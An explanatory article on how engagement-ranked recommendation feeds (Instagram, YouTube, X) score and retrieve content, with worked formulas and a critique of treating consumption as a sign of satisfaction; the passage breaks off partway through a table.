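# Recommendation Algorithms That Read Consumption as Satisfaction and Do Not Check What They Amplify

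## How a recommendation feed chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that picks which items a person will see from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Recommender systems fill the YouTube home page, the Instagram and Facebook feeds, the "For You" tab on X (formerly Twitter) and the product rows of online shops. A feed is the ordered list they produce. The simplest order is chronological, newest first, which both Instagram and Twitter used until 2016. Most large platforms now rank mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Engagement means any recorded action on an item, such as a click, a like, a reply or a minute of watching.

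Algorithmic ranking keeps people on the platforms longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a semi-chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over the following three months. The ordinary feeds in such comparisons use much more than engagement predictions, so the difference in time spent does not measure the effect of those predictions alone.

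### One request, stage by stage

Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, explains how Instagram chooses what to show when someone opens the app. The system gathers posts from accounts the person follows and removes those that break the Community Guidelines. A lightweight model picks roughly 700 of the rest, and "integrity processes" reduce the distribution of material that Meta considers problematic. Other models then predict what the person will do with each post, such as liking it, sending it to a friend, skipping it or turning the sound on. Finally, the system scores about 500 posts and sorts them by score, with some allowance for a mix of content types.

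Feeds that recommend posts from strangers have a harder first step. Instagram's Explore page draws on billions of items, too many to run through a computationally heavy model while a person waits. Meta's engineering post about Explore (2023) describes a funnel with four stages: retrieval, two rounds of ranking, and a final reranking.

Retrieval (also called candidate generation) relies partly on a pair of neural networks. One turns the user into a list of numbers and the other does the same for each item. Training pushes the two lists close together when the user is likely to engage with the item. Such a list is an embedding, and retrieval returns the items whose embeddings lie near the user's. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) gives the rule as

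C(u) = { i : sim(f_u, f_i) ≥ τ }

where C(u) is the set of candidates for user u, f_u and f_i are the embeddings of the user and the item, sim measures how alike they are, and τ is a threshold. This stage lets in some irrelevant items for the sake of losing few relevant ones, since later stages can throw the bad ones out.

On Explore, a light ranking model then cuts a few thousand candidates to the best 100, and a heavier model estimates the probability that the user will take each action on those. A final reranking step applies rules that may, for example, keep two posts by the same author apart or push down an item with a poor integrity score.

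Predicted engagement influences the selection well before the final scoring. The retrieval networks learn from engagement events, and the light ranker learns to predict which items the heavy ranker will put at the top. An item that these early models wrongly discard never reaches the heavy ranker, which might have rated it highly. The basic design is about a decade old. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described one model that generates candidates and a second that ranks them.

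### The scoring formula

The ranking models produce several probabilities for each item, and a feed needs one number to sort by. The usual answer is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σ_a w_a × P(a | u, i)

Here P(a | u, i) is the estimated probability that user u takes action a on item i, and w_a is the weight the company gives that action. The weight is positive for actions the company takes as good signs and negative for actions such as clicking "see less". Meta calls its version the value model and describes it as "our approximation of the value that each media brings to a user".

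The following example uses two posts, three actions and invented numbers. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, and Post B is an angry claim about the local mayor.

| Action | Weight | Probability, post A | Probability, post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| "Not interested" | −50 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

Score of A = (1 × 0.20) + (10 × 0.01) − (50 × 0.001) = 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = **0.25**

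Score of B = (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.06) − (50 × 0.004) = 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.20 = **0.45**

Post B goes first because the company gives replies a weight of 10, even though this person is four times as likely to like A and four times as likely to dismiss B. If the company valued replies less and set the weight at 5, the same predictions would give A, the photograph, a score of 0.20 and B a score of 0.15, so A would go first. The order flips at a weight of 6.

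Companies often adjust these weights. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) lists changing the weight on a prediction among the routine experiments that Instagram's engineers run. On Explore, an automated search can look for weights that raise a chosen goal metric without worsening certain others too much, and it sometimes takes more than a month to settle on them. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate the weights that would best retain users long term.

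The weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of actions that have already happened. After X published its weights in August 2026, some readers mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers explained that a report is on average over a thousand times less probable than a like, so its weight must be huge for it to count at all (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*).

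Not every feed uses a plain sum. Instagram (2020) described a value model that multiplies powers of probabilities:

value = P(like)^w₁ × (1 − P(not interested))^w₂

With positive weights, a post that the user will almost certainly not like scores near zero here, even if the user is very unlikely to dismiss it. More recent work uses another trained model to combine the predictions. *UniRec* (2026) tests one on logs from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, with the weighted sum among the baselines. The model's seven inputs are still predictions of what users will do. Production formulas are also far longer than the textbook one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they often have hundreds of extra terms and context-dependent changes to the weights, and some of the terms concern the item's quality.

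### Implicit and explicit feedback

The models need records of past actions to predict future ones. Implicit feedback is evidence of a person's taste taken from their behaviour, such as what they clicked, how long they watched or what they bought. Explicit feedback is evidence a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a tap on "not interested".

The line between explicit feedback and engagement is not always clear. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) counts a like as explicit feedback. Cunningham and colleagues count it as engagement, because it does not directly control what the feed shows next and because other users can see it, which makes it partly a message to friends.

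Platforms rely on implicit feedback mainly because they have far more of it than of ratings or survey answers. YouTube already had thumbs up, thumbs down and surveys when Covington and colleagues built their model, but they trained it on watches and counted a completed video as a positive example. They had orders of magnitude more viewing history than explicit feedback, which mattered most for obscure videos that hardly anyone had rated. The imbalance persists in *KuaiLive-M3* (2026), a live-streaming dataset with 35.8 million play records and 25,403 questionnaire responses, or about 1,400 plays per response. Complaints are also rare. In the data behind *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), 60 per cent of users had reported at most one in every thousand videos they saw. Users can skip a bad video with one tap but need several to reach the buttons for reporting it.

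Implicit feedback also requires no effort from the user and arrives immediately. Explore's ranking models can retrain every hour on what people have just done. Surveys have to interrupt people, who may not answer.

Behavioral signals are ambiguous. A click may be accidental, and a purchase may be a gift. A lack of interaction is even harder to interpret, because the person may have disliked the item or never seen it. Explicit answers are clearer, and although surveys collect fewer responses, platforms can send them to a random sample of users. Engagement comes disproportionately from a small fraction of very active users, so even a vast log can misrepresent the audience as a whole.

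### What a platform can measure, and what it can maximise

Cunningham and colleagues sort the available signals into six classes.

| Class | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | A user's action on an item | Click, comment, watch time |
| Retention | Whether people choose to come back to the platform | Daily active users, number of sessions |
| Quality metric | A score for the item itself, whoever is viewing | Spam score, toxicity score |
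| Item-level survey | An answer about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | An answer about the whole experience, or a general attitude | "Rate your YouTube experience today" |
| User control | A setting that changes what the feed will show | Block, mute, "see less like this" |

Only some of these signals fit easily into a formula that scores one post for one person. A model can predict whether someone will click on a post or how they will answer a survey about it. Retention is measured for each user over weeks, so it mostly enters the formula indirectly, when engineers choose weights that they think will bring people back. User controls give clear evidence, but on most platforms only a few per cent of users use any control other than the follow button.

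A signal can also serve as a goal at four levels, and people arguing about what platforms "maximise" tend to conflate them. A topline objective is a target for a team or the whole company, such as revenue or daily active users. A holdback objective is measured by comparing users who received a batch of new features with users who did not, typically over six to twelve months. A launch objective is used to decide whether one change goes live, usually after a test of a week or two. A value function objective, the lowest level, is a term in the ranking formula, such as the predicted probability of a click.

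The levels can give conflicting results. In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking for clicks alone to ranking for a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term. A two-week launch test scored on clicks would therefore have counted against the change, even though a year-long comparison scored on retention would have supported it.

So "the platform maximises engagement" is roughly right as a description of most ranking formulas, but may be wrong about what the company's managers want. Conversely, a stated goal may accurately describe what managers want but leave the formula unclear. YouTube gives long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the two goals of its algorithm, and Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) names "long-term value" as the primary objective, which the company gauges partly by asking people whether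 a post was worth their time. Both statements may be sincere, but neither shows how much weight a predicted survey answer carries relative to a predicted comment.

Meta's description of Instagram lists "How likely you are to enjoy this post" as one of the predictions the system makes. The prediction is based on evidence of engagement, including whether the person likes, comments on or reshares the post, and how much time they spend on it.

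### Five claims in a chain

That substitution is the first link in a common criticism of engagement-ranked feeds. Spelled out, the criticism makes five claims:

1. Platforms read consumption (what a person watches, reads, listens to or buys, as the platform logs it) as satisfaction, which is the person's own judgment, on reflection, that an item was worth their time.
2. Their models generalise from single acts to tastes for whole categories, so that one video about knife-sharpening becomes an interest in knives.
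3. The ranking score contains no test of whether content is true or good.
4. The feed's output becomes its next training data, because people can only react to what the feed has shown them.
5. What people see narrows as a result.

Each of these links needs its own evidence, although critics often present them as a single mechanism. A system can train on its own output without narrowing anyone's feed if it shows enough unfamiliar items. It can also predict a person's tastes accurately and still recommend falsehoods.

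That last case matters because a feed can leave two things unchecked. One is its inference about what the user values. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply because they are angry, click to find out what a post is about, and watch because they are tempted. They treat value as a hidden variable V and estimate P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the person values the item given everything they did with it. The standard weighted sum doesn't include this probability. It uses weights as a substitute, and somebody has to guess or tune them.

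The other is the content. In the worked example, post B scores 0.45 whether or not the mayor took the bribe, unless the truth changes how this viewer will react. Platforms do check content, often outside the sum of predicted actions. Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card* describes the 2022 version of Instagram's feed, which first scored every post and then demoted those that outside fact-checkers had identified as misinformation.

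A remedy for one gap may not close the other. A survey might show that the viewer replied to post B in fury and wished they had never seen it, which would correct the inference about the user. But another viewer may believe the claim, enjoy the post and sincerely rate it worth their time, and that answer would push a false post higher.

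## How viewing history becomes a profile of tastes by category

To recommend something a person has never watched, a system has to estimate what else they would like from what they have watched. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes one widely used method, which they used to build a recommender for a digital television service that collected no ratings. Their only data was a log of channel changes from about 300,000 set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes over four weeks.

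### Watching as evidence of liking

For each viewer u and programme i, Hu and colleagues write r_ui for the amount watched, measured in lengths of the programme. Someone who saw 70 per cent of a film has r = 0.7, and someone who saw it twice has r = 2. From r they derive two numbers. The preference p_ui is 1 if the viewer watched any of the programme and 0 if they watched none of it. The confidence c_ui is the weight the model gives to that preference:

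c_ui = 1 + α × r_ui

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows with viewing. A value of 40 worked well in their tests.

The model separates preference from confidence because the amount a person watches is a poor measure of how much they like something. They may see their favourite film once and watch a series they only quite like every week. A single viewing can also be unrelated to taste, since the viewer may have fallen asleep or stayed on the channel after the previous programme ended. Repeated viewing makes such accidents a less likely explanation, so the model treats it as firmer evidence that the person likes the programme at all.

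However, watching can only set p to 1, and watching more only raises the confidence. The only evidence of dislike is not having watched, which gets the minimum confidence of 1 because the viewer may never have heard of the programme. If someone hates a film but watches it ten times with a child who loves it, the model records a preference for the film with a confidence of 401.

Here are three programmes from an invented viewer's log:

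| Programme | What the viewer did | r | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking contest | Watched it twice to the end | 2 | 1 | 81 |
| Crime drama | Switched off after 6 of 60 minutes | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Chess final | Never watched it | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Training then finds an embedding x_u for every viewer and y_i for every programme. The model's predicted preference is their dot product, x_u · y_i, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The best embeddings are those that minimise

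Σ_(u,i) c_ui (p_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ (Σ_u ‖x_u‖² + Σ_i ‖y_i‖²)

The first part multiplies the squared error for each pair of viewer and programme by that pair's confidence, then adds up the results, including those for pairs where the viewer watched nothing. The second part penalises large numbers to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the log, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hu and colleagues solved the problem by holding the programmes' lists fixed while computing the best lists for viewers, then doing the reverse, and repeating this about ten times.

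In the table, predicting 0 for the crime drama adds 5 to the total, while predicting 1 for the chess final adds only 1. Watching six minutes of the drama before giving up therefore counts five times as heavily towards "likes it" as never watching the final counts towards "does not like it".

Hu and colleagues knew that the simple rule was too generous, so they adjusted it. Engineers can require a minimum amount of viewing before p becomes 1. To account for televisions left running, they gave less weight to each successive programme after a channel change, so that the third counted for half and the fifth for almost nothing. When they tested the system, they ignored any viewing of less than half a programme. These corrections all discount doubtful viewing, but under none of them does a viewing count as dislike.

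### From one programme to its neighbours

The model generalises through its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent viewers and programmes. Hu and colleagues gave each viewer between 10 and 200 numbers, far too few to record a separate preference for each of 17,000 programmes. To keep its errors small, the model has to give similar lists to programmes that the same people watch, so whatever it infers about one carries over to the others.

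A case with a single number per item shows the effect. Two baking contests have y = 1 and y = 0.9, and λ is 1. A viewer has watched the first contest once and the second never. With the programmes' numbers fixed, the best number for this viewer is

x = Σ c y p / (Σ c y² + λ) = 41 / (41 + 0.81 + 1) = 0.96

The predicted preference for the second contest is 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.86, even though the data record a 0 for it. The model treats one viewing as a liking for baking contests. If the viewer had given up after a tenth of an episode, the prediction would still be 0.66.

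Those figures assume that the viewer has passed over only one similar programme. If the catalogue held fifty unwatched contests at 0.9, the prediction after one viewing would fall to 0.45, and three viewings would raise it to 0.67. Unwatched neighbours therefore limit how much viewing raises the prediction for a category, but the limit is weaker when there are few of them.

Hu and colleagues also showed how to take a prediction apart. It equals a sum with one term for each programme the person has watched, and each term is the confidence in that viewing multiplied by the similarity between that programme and the recommended one:

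predicted preference for i = Σ_(j watched) similarity_u(i, j) × c_uj

The model recommended *Spider-Man* to one viewer. The five largest contributions came from *Batman: The Series*, *Superman: The Series*, *Pinky and The Brain*, *Power Rangers* and *The Legend of Tarzan*, which together made up 40 per cent of the total. Many other programmes supplied the rest.

Hu and colleagues call these "comic-related shows", which is reasonable, though "children's programmes" would also fit. For the same viewer, they describe the programmes behind a recommendation of *Life In The E.R.* as medical documentaries, but the list includes *Adoption Stories*, *Baby Diaries* and *Bringing Home Baby*. The model used no genre labels. A person named each group afterwards, and in both cases a second name fits about as well. The difference matters for later recommendations, because a viewer following superheroes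 and a parent keeping a six-year-old busy want different things on a Saturday night.

Several people may also share one account. Hu and colleagues expected better predictions for households that watched a great deal, as they had seen with rating data. Instead, accuracy was about the same for all households except those with almost no history. They suggest this may be because the heaviest accounts mix several people's viewing on one television. The profile then describes the household's combined habits, which may not match the tastes of anyone in it.

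### Two towers and an average

The 2008 model learns a list of numbers for each viewer directly, so a person who joins after training has no list until the system computes one. Instagram's Explore page uses a design called two-tower retrieval, which has one neural network for users and one for items. The user network computes the list from whatever data the system has about the person, including their past engagement.

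The two networks are combined only at the end, by taking the dot product of their embeddings. This design is fast because the platform can compute the items' embeddings in advance and search among them when someone opens the app. It also means that one short list of numbers must represent all of a person's tastes. In the YouTube system that Covington and colleagues described, the candidate model averaged the embeddings of the videos a person had watched, then combined the average with other facts about the user.

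Suppose, for simplicity, that the profile is just the average and that every embedding has two numbers. A user finishes a lentil recipe at (1, 0) and a video claiming that lentils cure diabetes at (0.9, 0.1). The average is (0.95, 0.05). Two more videos are available, a sober nutrition lecture at (0.8, 0) and one called "Seed oils are poison" at (1, 0.1).

Lecture: (0.95 × 0.8) + (0.05 × 0) = **0.76**

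Seed oils: (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = **0.955**

The algorithm puts the seed-oil video first. It computes the coordinates from patterns of engagement, not from whether the videos are true, so every number here would be the same if seed oils really were poison and the same people had watched the same videos.

The order does not depend on the diabetes video. If the user had watched only the recipe, the profile would be (1, 0), and the lecture would score 0.80 against 1.00 for the seed-oil video. Most of the gap comes from the lecture's first number, 0.8, which makes its list shorter overall. In trained systems, a short list often belongs to an item that attracts less engagement. A system that compared only the direction of the lists and ignored their length would give the lecture 0.9986 and the seed-oil video 0.9989, nearly a tie.

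Real embeddings have many more than two numbers, and some of those numbers may track dubious health claims if a distinct group of people watches such videos. With this more precise profile, a model could keep the seed-oil video away from people who skip videos like it, and it would find more of them for people who watch to the end.

### X's code: a history of actions

An average discards the order of events. It also treats two watched videos alike even if the user shared one and complained about the other. Newer ranking models instead take in the sequence of a user's actions. The best-documented example is the model behind X's "For You" tab. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X first released the model's code on 20 January 2026, in the GitHub repository xai-org/x-algorithm. X enlarged the release on 15 May and again on 13 August.

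X (2026) describes two sources of posts in the notes to the May release. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix uses a two-tower model to find posts from everyone else. Phoenix also ranks the combined set with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted this transformer from xAI's Grok-1 language model.

*hash based embeddings*, a third-party guide that quotes the code, lists what the ranking model receives about each past event: the post, its author, the actions the user took and the part of the app where the event happened. The transformer computes how much each event should count towards the post it is scoring, which an average profile cannot do. A recipe that someone liked last night can count heavily towards another recipe and hardly at all towards a football clip.

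The code uses hashing to convert the identity numbers of posts, authors and users into embeddings. According to the engineering newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, it multiplies each identity number by a constant, adds another constant, and takes remainders to get the number of a row in a table of embeddings. It repeats this with different constants and adds up the rows it finds. By default, it uses two hashes for each post. In a table of 1,000 rows, two given posts would land on the same row by chance about once in a thousand times, but on the same two rows only about once in a million.

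Because a hash is arbitrary, two posts about lentils get unrelated rows, and the model can learn that they are alike only from who engages with them.

X also built the ranker to score each candidate post using the user's history but not the other candidates. A post's score is therefore the same whatever else is in the batch, so the system can store and reuse it. For the same reason, a post debunking a claim does not affect the score of the post making the claim, even when both are candidates for the same feed.

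### What X predicts, and how it counts dislike

The May notes list 15 actions that the ranking model predicts for each post. Eleven are usually favorable signs: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, visiting the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, sharing, dwelling on the post and following the author. The other four are choosing "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post. According to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again*, the code predicts both whether a user dwells on a post and for how long.

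The August release added the production weights. Antipov gives these values:

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or send in a direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Follow an external link | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
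| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

One value is in dispute, since Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives 8 for a follow.

The negative weights are a real change from the television recommender. If the model gives a user a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 per cent chance of tapping "not interested", the like adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the score and the dismissal subtracts 0.001 × 43.2 = 0.043. The dismissal outweighs the like even though it is 50 times less likely. This kind of weighting was in use before 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* found a high weight on predicted negative feedback in the code that Twitter released in 2023, and concluded that users could improve their feeds by spending some time telling the system what they did not want.

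Dislikes generalise the way likes do. Antipov reports that, according to comments in X's code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people with similar behaviour. It counts for ranking only if the person reacting saw the post in their home feed, a rule meant to stop groups from organising mass complaints through a shared link.

The weights have changed since August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code released in early December, Mick lists the weight for "not interested" as −55.72 and the weight for a like as 0.708. Mick presents the new "not interested" weight as a heavier penalty. It is heavier in absolute terms, but it has fallen from 86 times the weight of a like in August to 79 times.

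X's model can also detect indifference. To estimate the probability of a like, it has to learn from posts that people saw and did not like, so a user who scrolls past every boxing clip will get low predictions for boxing. Hu and colleagues could not detect indifference because their log did not show whether a viewer had known about a programme and rejected it.

But the old asymmetry remains in how X treats viewing time. According to Mick, the December weights give a post a bonus of 0.385 when someone clicks on it and stays for at least ten seconds. A person who reads a long post with growing irritation and then puts the phone down has registered viewing time but no complaint. Elon Musk has since announced a ranking model that better predicts viewing time and a retrieval model trained on posts that people read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Training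 on finished posts resembles the minimum threshold that Hu and colleagues suggested for p. It screens out accidental clicks but still counts a reader who finishes an infuriating post as a success.

### The claim that X removed hand-made features

X says of the system, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that engineers choose and compute for a model because they expect it to matter, such as how often one user has replied to another. The 2023 system had hundreds of them, according to helloai. The new ranker receives the raw sequence of actions and learns for itself how to use it.

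X's model learned from what users did next how far to generalise from a single act, such as watching a knife-sharpening video. No engineer wrote a rule turning that view into an interest in knives. If most people who watch one such video ignore the second, a model that keeps predicting interest makes errors that training will reduce. Hu and colleagues likewise chose α = 40 because it produced good predictions. These systems can therefore correct the tendency to jump to conclusions that people complain about, but only when it shows up as a failure to engage. If the user watches the second knife video out of boredom or mild curiosity, the system treats the view as confirming its inference.

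The claim also applies only to the manual description of relevance, which X removed. X left in place many decisions about what to do with the model's estimate. People at X still choose the weights in the table above. Other hand-set rules in the August code multiply a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author, and halve the score of each further post by the same author, down to a minimum of a quarter. Posts older than 48 hours drop out before ranking. Separate classifiers label posts for spam and policy violations.

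### Named categories and learned ones

A category preference is an estimate of how much a person likes a whole kind of content. Some categories are named by people. For example, the May version of X's code takes in the topics a user follows, and includes a source that retrieves posts by topic and a classifier that assigns posts to categories. Other categories exist only as groups in the data, like the superhero programmes in the television study, which were grouped only because their audiences overlapped.

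X uses both. Its August release includes SimClusters, a component of the 2023 system that now helps Phoenix find posts from strangers. The repository for the 2023 system, *the algorithm*, describes SimClusters as a way of detecting communities of users. A post is positioned by the communities of the people who engage with it, regardless of its text. Part of the older system either survived X's rewrite or came back. The programming languages also suggest this. The May code was all Rust and Python, but Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that about 24 per cent of the August code is in Scala, the main language of the 2023 system.

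The difference matters most when the inference is wrong. Someone X lists as interested in "Boxing" can understand the label and, if the app shows it to them, object to it. A learned group has no name, so the user can dismiss individual posts and hope the model identifies what they have in common, but a dismissal is as ambiguous as a viewing. A person who taps "not interested" on the diabetes video may be tired of lentils or of miracle cures.

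Semantic IDs, a recent technique, fall between the two kinds of category. A semantic ID is a short code that a system computes from an item's content, such as its text, images and sound, so that similar items get codes that begin alike. In one common method, a model first turns the content into an embedding. The system then finds the nearest point in a fixed set of numbered reference points and uses that point's number as the first digit of the code. It subtracts the point from the embedding, matches the remainder against a second set of points to get the second digit, and so on.

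The four food videos can serve again, if their coordinates now come from content. Let reference point 7 lie at (0.9, 0) and reference point 3 at (0, 0.9). All four videos are nearest to point 7. Subtracting it leaves these remainders, and a second set of points numbers them:

| Video | Embedding | Remainder after first digit | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil recipe | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 7-1 |
| "Lentils cure diabetes" | (0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 7-2 |
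| Nutrition lecture | (0.8, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | 7-3 |
| "Seed oils are poison" | (1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 7-4 |

A boxing match at (0, 1) would get a code starting with 3. The first digit acts as a category, such as "food", although nobody named it, and later digits make finer distinctions. A model that learns that someone engages with codes starting with 7 has therefore learned a category preference.

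Large video platforms have adopted such codes. OneRec at Kuaishou and PLUM at YouTube, both from 2025, recommend videos by predicting the next video's code one digit at a time. The codes are attractive mainly because they help with new videos. A newly uploaded video identified by a hashed number has an embedding that no one's behaviour has shaped yet. If it instead has a semantic ID that begins with a 7, the model can immediately apply what it has learned about other videos whose IDs begin with a 7.

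A false video can also benefit from past engagement with other videos. A new video promoting a miracle cure gains from years of engagement with honest recipes because the system groups them by subject. Unlike a system that relies on engagement alone, this one analyzes the video's content, but only to determine what it resembles.

### What the generalising gets right

A system that never generalised could only offer people more of exactly what they had already watched. The usual defence of these models is that recommending similar items also helps people find things they like but would not have thought to search for. Someone who liked one lentil recipe may enjoy a series on Ethiopian cooking that they had never heard of.

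The television study offers some support. Hu and colleagues trained their model on four weeks of viewing and tested it on the following week, excluding programmes that each household had already watched. The model ranked the whole catalogue for each household from most to least appealing. About 27 per cent of newly watched programmes fell in the top 1 per cent of that list, or roughly the top 170 of 17,000, compared with the 1 per cent expected from random ordering.

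They also measured how far down the list the watched programmes fell on average:

| Method | Average position (0% is the top) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 50% |
| Most popular first | 16.46% |
| Programmes similar to those already watched | 10.74% |
| Embeddings with 200 numbers | 8.35% |

The gap between the second row and the last is the gain from using personal profiles instead of showing everyone the most popular programmes. With embeddings of 100 numbers, the average position was 8.56 per cent, and it worsened to 10.49 per cent when the team left out the confidence weights. So inferring liking from watching, though crude, captures something stable about households that carries over to programmes they have not seen.

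It is harder to establish whether the model leads people to things they would have missed. Hu and colleagues could not track how viewers reacted to the recommendations, and they point out that a recommender is meant to direct people to things they might not otherwise have found, not to predict what they will watch. They thought that removing repeat viewings brought the test closer to that aim, but that a proper evaluation would require surveys or detailed studies of users. Their model was also far less accurate for programmes that few people watched, which are the ones a viewer is least likely to find unaided. A prediction counted as correct if the household watched at least half of the programme, whether or not anyone enjoyed it.

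## Whether consuming something shows satisfaction with it

The usual reason for expecting people to be satisfied with what they watch is revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. The idea comes from economics, where it began as something more modest. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, describe the approach, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, as treating preferences merely as a way of organising observed and predicted choices. Such a scheme can predict the next click and implies nothing about satisfaction. Welfare economists went further and took preferences as a measure of how well off a person is. That was the consensus until behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*

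A feed that ranks by consumption needs the stronger version, which has four premises:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. Continuing to watch is a choice.
3. The options on offer include what they would want.
4. The later self agrees with the earlier one.

People who watch a video may not judge, on reflection, that it was worth their time. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, name five conditions that make choices a poor guide to a person's actual interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices between now and later. A video feed can meet four of them. The next video starts by itself, the viewer has not seen it before, the uploader wrote the title to attract clicks, and the viewer who stays up watching is tired the next morning.

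### People choose what they prefer

Someone sees a post about bus lanes, gets angry and writes a reply. Once the post has annoyed them, they prefer replying to keeping quiet. But the platform uses the reply to decide whether to show them more posts like it, even though they never had a choice between a feed with the post and one without it.

Clicks have a related weakness, because people click on a title and a picture before they have seen the content. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that most systems log a disappointing visit as a click and treat it as a success.

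Consumption can show satisfaction even when the content upsets people. A viewer who cries through the last half-hour of a sad film may be very glad to have watched it, and a platform that replaced watch time with some measure of mood would wrongly demote the film. Similarly, an angry reply doesn't prove regret, since some people enjoy a good argument.

### Continuing to watch is a choice

If a viewer goes out and leaves a series playing, the platform may log three more episodes that nobody chose. Engineers can partly correct for this, as Hu and colleagues did for televisions left running. Behaviour is harder to interpret when the viewer is present and lets the next item play.

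*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts on calm music while working. The app then automatically plays more songs, including some by a singer the listener loves but finds distracting. The listener chose only the first song, and how many more play depends partly on how much effort it takes to stop them. Turning autoplay on can therefore lengthen the listening record without any change in taste.

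Watching more isn't necessarily better, even when the watching is fully deliberate. Suppose a person wants to know how to reset a boiler, finds a 20-second clip that explains it, and closes the app. A ranking based on minutes watched would favour a 12-minute video with the same answer near the end. Counting completed videos would treat the clip more fairly, but closing the app would still look like a loss. Griffith, in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, describes job sites as an extreme case. The ideal recommendation gets the user a job, and then they have no reason to return, so time on the site and return visits both measure failure.

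### The options on offer include what people would want

Someone repairing a washing machine plays a video three times because the narrator rushes through the belt step. The television model of Hu and colleagues would give this video a confidence of 1 + 40 × 3 = 121, compared with 41 for a clear video watched once. Each replay was sensible because the person had found nothing better, but it shows only that they preferred the video to their other options, and it may still be bad.

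*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) studies this problem with a model in which users have perfect self-control. On each visit, a user takes either the best item the platform shows or an option outside the platform. Most users prefer popular content, and a minority prefer niche content. The platform doesn't know at first which kind each user prefers, but can learn from what they pick.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, everyone has something else to do that is worth 1 to them. Popular films are worth 2 to everyone, and a niche film is worth 6 to one person in ten and 0 to the rest. If the platform shows two popular films, everyone watches one and the average benefit is 2. If it replaces one with the niche film, everyone still watches something, and the average benefit rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4. Engagement is the same in both cases, so a platform that measures only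 engagement has no reason to make the swap. It may even have a slight reason not to, because in practice a second popular film will attract a few people who disliked the first.

The paper proposes a policy called PEAR, which starts with a mixture of popular and niche items and personalises as it learns. In this model, ranking by engagement can significantly reduce users' utility, while showing niche items beside popular ones need not reduce engagement much. The paper also proves that PEAR comes close to maximising both utility and engagement at once, but only in a limiting case where, among other things, the platform values the future almost as much as the present.

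How much users gain depends on the model's assumptions about the value of niche content to the people who like it. The mechanism is plausible wherever a screen shows several items, since a user who dislikes the risky item can still choose a popular one next to it. An app that plays one video at a time has less room to experiment, because the user has no alternative on the screen when a risky video fails.

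### The later self agrees with the earlier one

A person can enjoy something and wish they didn't. Ashton and Franklin (2022) call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference, and give the example of a guilty pleasure, a film that someone likes but would rather not like. Another viewer may be happy to like the same film. Both watch to the end, so their viewing records are identical.

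*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this kind of conflict. It starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest may eat the new chips too, while hoping that someone will move the bowl.

The model divides a person into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. The reflective self looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's actual ones. They call the selves "system 1" and "system 2", though they don't rely on the psychological theory behind those names. Four quantities determine what happens:

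| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Moreishness, the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then goes straight to the next item |
| q | Span, the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more |
| v | Value, the average benefit of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more |
| W | What the person could have gained elsewhere in the time that one item takes |

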